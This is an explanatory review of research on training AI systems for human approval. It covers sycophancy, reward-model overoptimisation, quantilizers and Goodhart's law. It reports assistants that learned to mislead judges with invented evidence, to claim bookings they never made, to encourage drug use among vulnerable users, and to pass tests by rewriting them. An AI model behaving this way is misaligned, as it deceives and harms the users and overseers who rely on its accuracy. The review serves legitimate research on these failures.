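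Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ that keeps agreement steady on average. Agreement can still rise on some prompts as long as it falls on others.

The penalty works only if a detector can reliably identify both agreement and false beliefs. People often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can support a false belief by leaving things out. If the detector misses such answers, training will favour them because they receive the reward without the penalty. If it mistakes a true belief for a false one, training will teach the assistant to contradict users who are right. Checking a trivia question against an answer key is easy, but detecting the business owner's mistake about her contract takes the judgement that the evaluators lacked.

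Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one would.

### What the comparison data reward

Sharma and colleagues found early evidence that people comparing answers favour those that agree with the user. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these labels which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one.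 Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an assistant that Anthropic released in 2023, on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic answer had an advantage in this comparison, because it was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

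Crowd workers who compared the same kinds of answer generally preferred the correction that came with an explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the false beliefs, and they could not look anything up, so their errors suggest that they could not tell which answer was true, rather than that they enjoyed being agreed with.

Best-of-N selection with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured, including repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to give warmer feedback on work that the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model cannot be the only cause.

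Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separate appropriate agreement from sycophancy more carefully. An automatic grader labelled users' claims in three preference datasets as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and rated how far each answer agreed with them. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

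| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases in which the user was right, which weakens the simple claim that people teach models to flatter them. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a reward model could still learn from these cases that agreement in general earns a high score. The theorem about B and Δ doesn't cover this, because it treats each prompt separately and assumes unlimited comparisons for each one, whereas a real reward model has to generalise from one prompt to another.

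The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because that person will tend to favour answers that match their own mistakes. But the datasets also differ in their instructions and in the models that wrote the answers, so this comparison can't show whether the conjecture is right.

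Replacing human judges with rules or other models can introduce the same problem, although Shapira and colleagues suggest it might avoid these biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an automatic judge whose grading instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played down the same values. The researchers had chosen 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, whereas randomly chosen values sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

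### Whether users prefer agreeable advice

Users have more at stake than paid annotators, and their ratings can also enter training, as they did for OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute in which online commenters had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either took the narrator's side or did not. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model over eight rounds.

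In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also became more certain that they were in the right, and their willingness to apologise or make amends fell by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants and again find less willingness to repair the conflict.

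In the live experiment, the non-sycophantic model had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever they were. Participants may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being flattered, and an adviser that weighed both sides might have done better.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with three different sets of instructions and a baseline with no special instructions. The objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

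Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version lower than the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline. In a separate study, 198 people used the same versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails.

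These ratings show that users can mark down a more accurate assistant, but not that they prefer false answers. The policy questions had no correct answer, so the participants never saw an assistant give up a true claim to please them. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together. If tone explains the lower ratings, disagreeing more warmly could close the gap, but a dislike of disagreement itself would be harder to fix.

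In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When asked which they wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice. A reward model trained on which assistant people want to talk to again could therefore favour agreement more than one trained on which assistant's advice they consider objective.

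## Taking the highest score or anything above a pass mark

An extreme score may come from an error in the scoring, so choosing at random among the actions that reach a pass mark seems safer than taking the highest-rated one. Raising the pass mark can make results better or worse, depending on which actions still pass.

Suppose 80% of the actions open to an AI adviser are accurate and 20% are pleasing but wrong. At a low pass mark, an easily pleased evaluator passes 60% of the accurate actions and 90% of the wrong ones. The passing actions are 48% + 18% = 66% of the total, and 27% of them are wrong. At a higher pass mark, she passes 10% of the accurate actions and 50% of the wrong ones, so 56% of the passing actions are wrong. A second evaluator passes accurate actions at the same rates but passes fewer of the wrong ones.

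| Evaluator | Pass mark | Accurate actions that pass | Wrong actions that pass | Wrong share of passing actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | Low | 60% | 90% | 27% |
| Easily pleased | High | 10% | 50% | 56% |
| Catches errors | Low | 60% | 30% | 11% |
| Catches errors | High | 10% | 2% | 5% |

Selecting actions that score above a pass mark multiplies the odds of a wrong action by the ratio of the wrong actions' pass rate to the accurate actions' pass rate. A stricter mark helps only if it lowers this ratio. The stricter mark raises the ratio from 1.5 to 5 for the first evaluator and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2 for the second.

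Raising the pass mark can increase the share of wrong actions among those that pass, even when wrong actions score lower on average. Suppose 20% of actions are wrong, and both groups' scores follow bell curves. Accurate actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong actions have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. With a pass mark of 0, about 17% of the actions that pass are wrong. With a mark of 2, the share is 54%, and with a mark of 3 it is 88%. This happens because the wrong actions' scores vary more, so they make up most of the highest scores. A developer who checked the evaluator only at a mark of 0 would conclude that the evaluator was reliable.

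Taking the highest score is equivalent to raising the pass mark until only the top action passes. Accepting anything above a lower pass mark is therefore safer when most of the actions with the highest approval are wrong. When the evaluator catches errors, a low pass mark lets through more mistakes than a high one.

### A bound on the harm

One guarantee holds for any evaluator. Draw actions from a base distribution, such as the actions people ordinarily take, and keep those that pass. Let c be the harm an action does, which is never negative, and let q be the probability that a drawn action passes. Then

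E[c | pass] = E[c · 1(pass)] / q ≤ E[c] / q,

where 1(pass) is 1 for a passing action and 0 otherwise. The inequality holds because leaving out the failing actions cannot add harm. Expected harm after selection is therefore at most the base harm divided by the pass probability.

If each wrong action counts as one unit of harm, the base harm in the first example is 0.2. At the easily pleased evaluator's low mark, q is 0.66 and the bound is 0.30, close to the actual 0.27. At her high mark, q is 0.18 and the bound is 1.11, which is uninformative because the share of wrong actions cannot exceed 1. The bound is uninformative whenever q is at most the base harm divided by the worst possible harm.

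The bound also holds only if the system draws its actions from the base distribution. A planner that searches for a passing action in some other way may find a harmful one that people almost never take.

Taking the highest score has a similar bound if the system chooses from a limited sample. Best-of-N can return an action only if it is among the N draws, so it is at most N times as likely to return any given action as a single draw is. Its expected harm is therefore at most N times that of a single draw. This means that taking the best of four draws has a stronger guarantee than choosing at random among actions above a pass mark that only one draw in a hundred reaches.

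### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this idea into a decision rule in a 2016 paper. Her quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. It sets the share of actions that pass, whereas an approval threshold sets a minimum score. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it takes the highest-scoring action that the base distribution can produce.

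According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, the expected cost of choosing from the top tenth is guaranteed to be at most 10 times that of following the base distribution. For the top hundredth, the limit is 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under the same limit on cost.

Whether this guarantee is useful depends on how much the scores improve. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a version that includes both. If scores never underrate an action, and overrate actions from the base distribution by at most k on average, then

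expected real value ≥ expected score − k/q.

Suppose actions from the base distribution have an average score of 10 and k is 2, which guarantees a real value of at least 8. If the top tenth have an average score of 40, choosing from them guarantees at least 40 − 20 = 20. If the top hundredth average 70, the guarantee is 70 − 200 = −130. The real value might be much higher, but the assumptions don't ensure it.

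The guarantee requires that scores never underrate an action, which is a serious limitation for approval. Errors from overrating and underrating can cancel out in the base distribution, so the average error looks small, but selecting for high scores then keeps the overrated actions. If evaluators can underrate an action by up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. The business owner in the contract example underrated a warning by 60, and with c = 60 the guarantee for the top tenth would fall by another 540. Carey proves that without a limit on underrating, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee.

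Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, such as a hopping robot that scored points for leaning forward. In all three, the quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximise the score. Only the strictest quantilizer on the hopping task did substantially better than simple imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey notes that the trained quantilizers only approximated the ideal rule and learned from samples of the base distribution.

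*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the method's appeal with a large heap of apples. If only one apple is rotten, a random choice is very likely safe, whereas a determined search might pick out only bad ones. The paper also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. Human behaviour is an obvious candidate, but advisers who often flatter their clients would provide a poor base.

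MIRI adds that quantilizers behave badly in repeated games. One possible reason is that the effect of selection multiplies with each step. A system that chooses from the top tenth of actions at each of six steps can make a harmful sequence up to a million times as likely as under the base distribution.

An old objection to systems that seek only a good enough result is that they might reach it by building another system that maximises. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if building such a system is very rare in its base distribution. How to train a quantilizer remains an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

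### Goodhart's law for approval

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. How badly approval fails as a target depends on the size of the scoring errors and on how they relate to real value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure.

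In the mildest case, the score is the real value V plus an independent error X, and both follow bell curves. If V and X average zero, an action's expected real value is its score multiplied by Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)]. With equal variances, an action that scores 10 has an expected real value of 5. The gap between the score and the expected real value grows as the score rises, but actions with higher scores are still better on average.

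Large, rare errors are more dangerous. Suppose real values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and scores are accurate except that one action in a thousand, regardless of its value, gets 100 extra points. At a pass mark of 9, about 99% of passing actions have accurate scores, and the average real value is about 9.5. At a pass mark of 11, only actions with the extra points pass, and their average real value is 5, the same as with no selection.

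Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Suppose the error X is independent of the real value V, meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than V. Then the average real value of the passing actions falls back to the base average as the pass mark rises without limit. If X instead has sufficiently light tails and V has no upper limit, the average real value grows without limit.

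The usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the reference model does not solve the heavy-tail problem. Training can raise the probability of a very rare answer with an enormous score t to c/t, for some fixed c. This adds about c to the average reward, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence approaches zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues therefore conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works.

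They also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text with unusually high scores. Using the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while greatly increasing the divergence. The models were small by current standards, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

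Light tails do not guarantee good results if the error is related to the real value. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, V follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When V is between −1 and 1, the error has a standard deviation of 2. Outside that range, scores are exact. Very high scores come mostly from middling actions with large errors, so the average real value of passing actions returns to 0 as the mark rises.

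Limiting ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 removes heavy tails but not this second problem. Even if the easily pleased evaluator used such a scale, a stricter pass mark would still double the share of wrong actions. Kwa and colleagues also warn that a limit can introduce its own errors. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to stop a large loss from becoming enormous.

### How far a system can optimise a reward model

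Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human evaluators and trained smaller proxy models on its judgements. They then selected answers with the proxies and scored those answers with the gold model. As selection became stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell.

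For best-of-N, the change in the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

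If independent, light-tailed error were the only problem, the gold score would have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because the proxy's errors were related to quality, so answers it greatly overrated tended to be worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

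More recent work relates the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in real reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the allowed divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of real rewards, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and may reduce the real reward. Developers should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of M. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the gain by about a quarter. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, this type of formula explained 97%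 to 99% of the variation.

Both sets of experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so they measure how well a proxy predicts its evaluator. They do not measure the approval gap. If the gold model were mistaken, its scores could rise while the advice got worse.

Label noise can make it harmful to pick the highest-scoring response even from a modest number of samples. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier finding that best-of-N got worse once N exceeded 16 with 25% label noise, which is roughly the level of disagreement among real annotators. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reviews research that found that combining several reward models reduces such problems but does not eliminate them.

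Another approach is to select less strongly. Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one at random, with higher probability for higher scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a variant, Best-of-Poisson, that picks the highest-scoring of a random number of candidates. A single parameter sets the average number, so developers can adjust how strongly they select without retraining the model.

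*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared hard selection, which takes the highest-scoring candidate, with soft selection in models that control robots, using 75 candidates and three kinds of scoring error. The best soft setting depended on the kind of error. For one kind, the robot completed its task safely 43.8% of the time with no selection, 48.7% with hard selection, and 53.0% with soft selection. Safety violations fell from 10.3% with no selection to 7.8% with hard selection and 5.2% with soft selection. Very soft selection lost most of the gain over not selecting. With another kind of error, soft selection raised safe completion by only 1.3 percentage points over hard selection.

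### Pass marks in training

Automatic checks of code and mathematics usually grade answers as pass or fail. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, training with the usual penalty ideally raises the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. As the penalty weakens, the model approaches its original distribution restricted to passing answers, so the bound applies with q equal to the original pass rate. With a graded score, weakening the penalty would instead keep pushing the model towards the highest scores. Actual training can depart from this ideal and settle on a few passing answers, good or bad, because all passing answers earn the same reward.

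The bound is weak on hard tasks, where q is small. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 solves a programming problem and two in 1,000 pass by rewriting the tests, a known exploit listed by Wang and colleagues. Then two-thirds of the passing attempts are cheats, although only 0.2% of the original model's attempts were.

A thumbs-up is also a pass, with a mark set by the user. But a reward model trained to predict the probability of a thumbs-up gives each answer a graded score, and training against that score selects for the maximum again. A developer who instead fine-tunes a model on every conversation with a thumbs-up applies a threshold. If only 2% of conversations receive one, the bound allows up to 50 times the base harm.

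"Rejection sampling" can refer to either rule. Gao and colleagues use it as another name for best-of-N, but developers also use it for keeping every answer above a pass mark and training the model on those answers. Repeating this process with each new model can gradually give a lenient mark the effect of a strict one. In the first example, the easily pleased evaluator's low mark multiplies the odds of a wrong action by 1.5 in each round. If each new model reproduces the mixture of actions that passed, and her pass rates stay the same, the share of wrong actions grows from 20% to 27%, 36% and 46% over three rounds. With the evaluator who catches errors, the share falls to 3% after three rounds.

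## Cases in which approval and correctness were measured separately

Testing whether training for approval also makes answers more correct requires tasks with known right answers and judges who don't know them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on two such tasks and paid people to judge the results. After RLHF, the judges approved more of the outputs, but hardly more of them were correct. The models were small and are now old, and other researchers later found faults in the training that probably made the effect larger.

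### Reading questions and programming problems

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. The model had to choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, a set of problems with an average of 34 unit tests each, where a unit test runs a program on one input and checks the output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

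Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated a human judge by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. They based this rule on a pilot study in which people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63), and more strongly than actual correctness did (0.49).

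Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on tests of their own. The judges did not know which outputs came from before RLHF and which from after, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers calculated four measures:

- Correctness: the share of outputs that are right.
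- Approval: the share that a judge thinks are right, with confidence above 50%.
- Evaluation error: the share on which the judge's verdict is wrong.
- False positive rate: the share of wrong outputs that a judge approves, counted only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Setting | Approval | Evaluation error | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
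| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Evaluation error is wrong approvals plus wrong rejections, while approval minus correctness is wrong approvals minus wrong rejections. For the programs, if correctness stayed the same, both quantities rose by about 14 points, so wrong approvals rose by about 14 points and wrong rejections hardly changed. In the first reading setting, the judges ended up less accurate than chance.

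The judges spent the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both versions of the model, and slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on those written before it (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness does not explain their extra errors. The increase was also widespread. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues looked at what had misled the judges. Before RLHF, the model's argument for a wrong answer might start in favor of one option and end in favor of the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and their logical mistakes were harder to see. The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but did so more convincingly after. In one case, it made up a quotation full of statistics about academic publishing, and a judge cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing.

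The later programs had more complicated structures and fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges look for, such as reading past the end of a list. One of them passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with real correctness as the reward and had people judge a sample of 160 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than under the flawed reward. This suggests that the models learned to convince people of wrong answers because of the flawed reward, not because of reinforcement learning in general. On the reading task, the models trained on correctness gave poor explanations because the reward did not depend on the argument, and judges often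 answered that they were unsure.

The judges had at most ten minutes for each output and reported only how confident they were that it was correct. More expert judges or more detailed feedback might have produced a different result.

### When the reward model can read the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two major problems with the reading task. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens of the passage, because the code cut off the rest. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question.

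If a model cannot find the right answer and its reward model cannot recognise it, training can teach the model little except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time and argued for it.

The researchers then fixed the setup for the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage and told the reward model which quotations really appeared in it. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. The reward also rose, so in this case training for a predicted preference made the model more accurate.

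To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the missing-text problem but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on access to the passage. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It did not fall this time, so the newer model or the new instructions may have been enough to prevent that decline.

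The programming results had a similar but smaller problem. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or test the other reward model for the reading task. They also did not repeat the study with human judges, so they have not shown that people would make fewer errors with the repaired model.

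Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real judges often lack the time to check a long source. Their own judges could see the whole passage but could not have read it carefully in three minutes. Limited information suits a study of weak supervision, but it makes the results a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Developers can usually give a reward model the document an answer is about, though they cannot give it information about the future, which was what was missing in the case of the business owner's contract.

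Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They distinguish between feedback from paid annotators, which Wen and colleagues set out to imitate, and feedback from users, which they say has already caused this problem in real products.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training a language model on user ratings. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose earlier safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round of training, the researchers collected conversations, kept the ones with the best and worst ratings, and trained the model to write replies more like the best and less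 like the worst.

They built four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble:

- Therapy talk: the user wants to do something harmful, such as return to a drug, and likes encouragement.
- Booking: the assistant's booking tool fails, but the user cannot see the error message.
- Advice on an action: the user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skip a vital medicine, and enjoys it if they do.
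- Political questions: the user's question reveals an opinion, and the user likes agreement.

When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the assistant learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, reported bookings it had not made, left out the risks of harmful actions, and agreed with extreme political views.

Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take heroin, so Williams and colleagues also trained an assistant with a mixed population of therapy users, only 2% of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to give harmful encouragement to those users while advising everyone else properly. It could tell the two groups apart from notes about each user's history and character. In one example, two users sent the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. The assistant offered to help the user described as independent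 understand his anger, but told the user described as gullible that his staff and family were weak and incompetent.

Training can favour this because it can earn a higher average rating than giving everyone good advice. Suppose the vulnerable 2% of users rate encouragement 0.9 and good advice 0.3, while everyone else rates encouragement 0.1 and good advice 0.8. Good advice for everyone then earns an average rating of 0.790, encouragement for everyone earns 0.116, and encouragement for the vulnerable users with good advice for the rest earns 0.802. A developer watching the average would see a slight improvement of 0.012, even though every vulnerable user now gets harmful advice.

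In further experiments, half of the users rewarded harmful behaviour, and the assistant had weaker clues about which ones did. It could still learn to target those users based on arbitrary traits, small differences in their first messages, or what they said later in the conversation, though in some of these settings it was somewhat worse at telling them apart from the other users.

The researchers then tried two ways to prevent the harm. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but no filter they tried was best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming false success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. When one user worried that subtitles at a film festival might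 be tiring, the assistant agreed and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying a pass. The filter was less likely to flag this as harmful, and a user might also be less likely to notice the harm.

Standard tests also did not detect much of the damage. On a benchmark for sycophantic answers, where lower scores are better, the assistant scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after therapy training with the 2% group. A therapy assistant trained with extra safety data scored better, at 0.06, but still encouraged harmful behaviour. These benchmarks lack the clues that trigger the targeted replies, so Williams and colleagues recommend checking outputs from the conversations used in training.

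The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what those users rewarded. The results therefore show what this training can produce if some users rate harmful replies highly, but not how many real users do so or how easily an assistant could identify them. Williams and colleagues argue that the proportion matters less than it seems, because the training produced harmful replies even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded them. They also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can learn to exploit weaknesses that annotators share but cannot adapt its replies to one annotator's.

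### Misleading answers without an intention to deceive

Higher approval without higher accuracy does not show that a model intended to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty, a false answer is dishonest only if the agent considers another answer more probable. In the reading task, the model often lacked the text it needed to know that its answer was wrong.

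Wen and colleagues also tested a probe of the model's internal activations. An earlier probe of this kind had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write bad code when given a certain trigger. Wen and colleagues' best probe did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF model. The model may not have represented its errors internally, or the probe may have failed to find a representation that was there.

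The booking assistant is a clearer example of a false statement, because its input included the error message when it said the booking had succeeded. It also had an instruction not to give false information after an error. But as Emmons noted, an agent can learn such behaviour by trial and error, without planning to mislead anyone.

Williams and colleagues looked for such plans by giving the trained models a hidden space to reason in before replying. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but most noticeably it justified whatever behaviour the training had rewarded, much as people find reasons for what they already want to do. A model's written reasoning may not describe what produced its reply, so this evidence cannot settle whether the manipulation was deliberate. Experiments that vary the information a model is given about its grader can test this more directly.

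### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User approval can influence a real product, as it did with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an updated version on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

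OpenAI trains model updates with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, among other things. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse.

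Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare the ratings and usage of a small group given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

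By Sunday, April 27, two days after the full release, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce sycophancy. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to stop a release, even when user ratings were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction could catch advice that users come to regret, but users may remain satisfied with a false answer if they never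 discover the error.

The incident is strong evidence that user approval can lead to the wrong release decision. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither account gives figures for the rise in approval or for any change in the model's factual accuracy. OpenAI did not suggest that the model intended to deceive anyone.

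### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies also find approval rising along with undesirable behaviour, but few measure correctness as directly as Wen and colleagues did. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF for four kinds of misleading language. It reports that more than 80% of responses received the top rating of 5 after RLHF, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On a set of political questions, vague wording increased by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2%, and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) by 4.1%. All four also increased in a test with a shopping adviser. These measures reflect misleading style as much as error, since a vague answer can still be correct.

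*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential for disempowerment, meaning that they could weaken a person's control over their own judgements and choices. Some users consulted the assistant compulsively and asked it to make everyday decisions, such as whether to shower or eat first. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the ratings were not higher in every case. The study is observational, so it cannot show that training on these ratings would make an assistant more disempowering, but it suggests that the ratings would reward some conversations that could weaken users' control.

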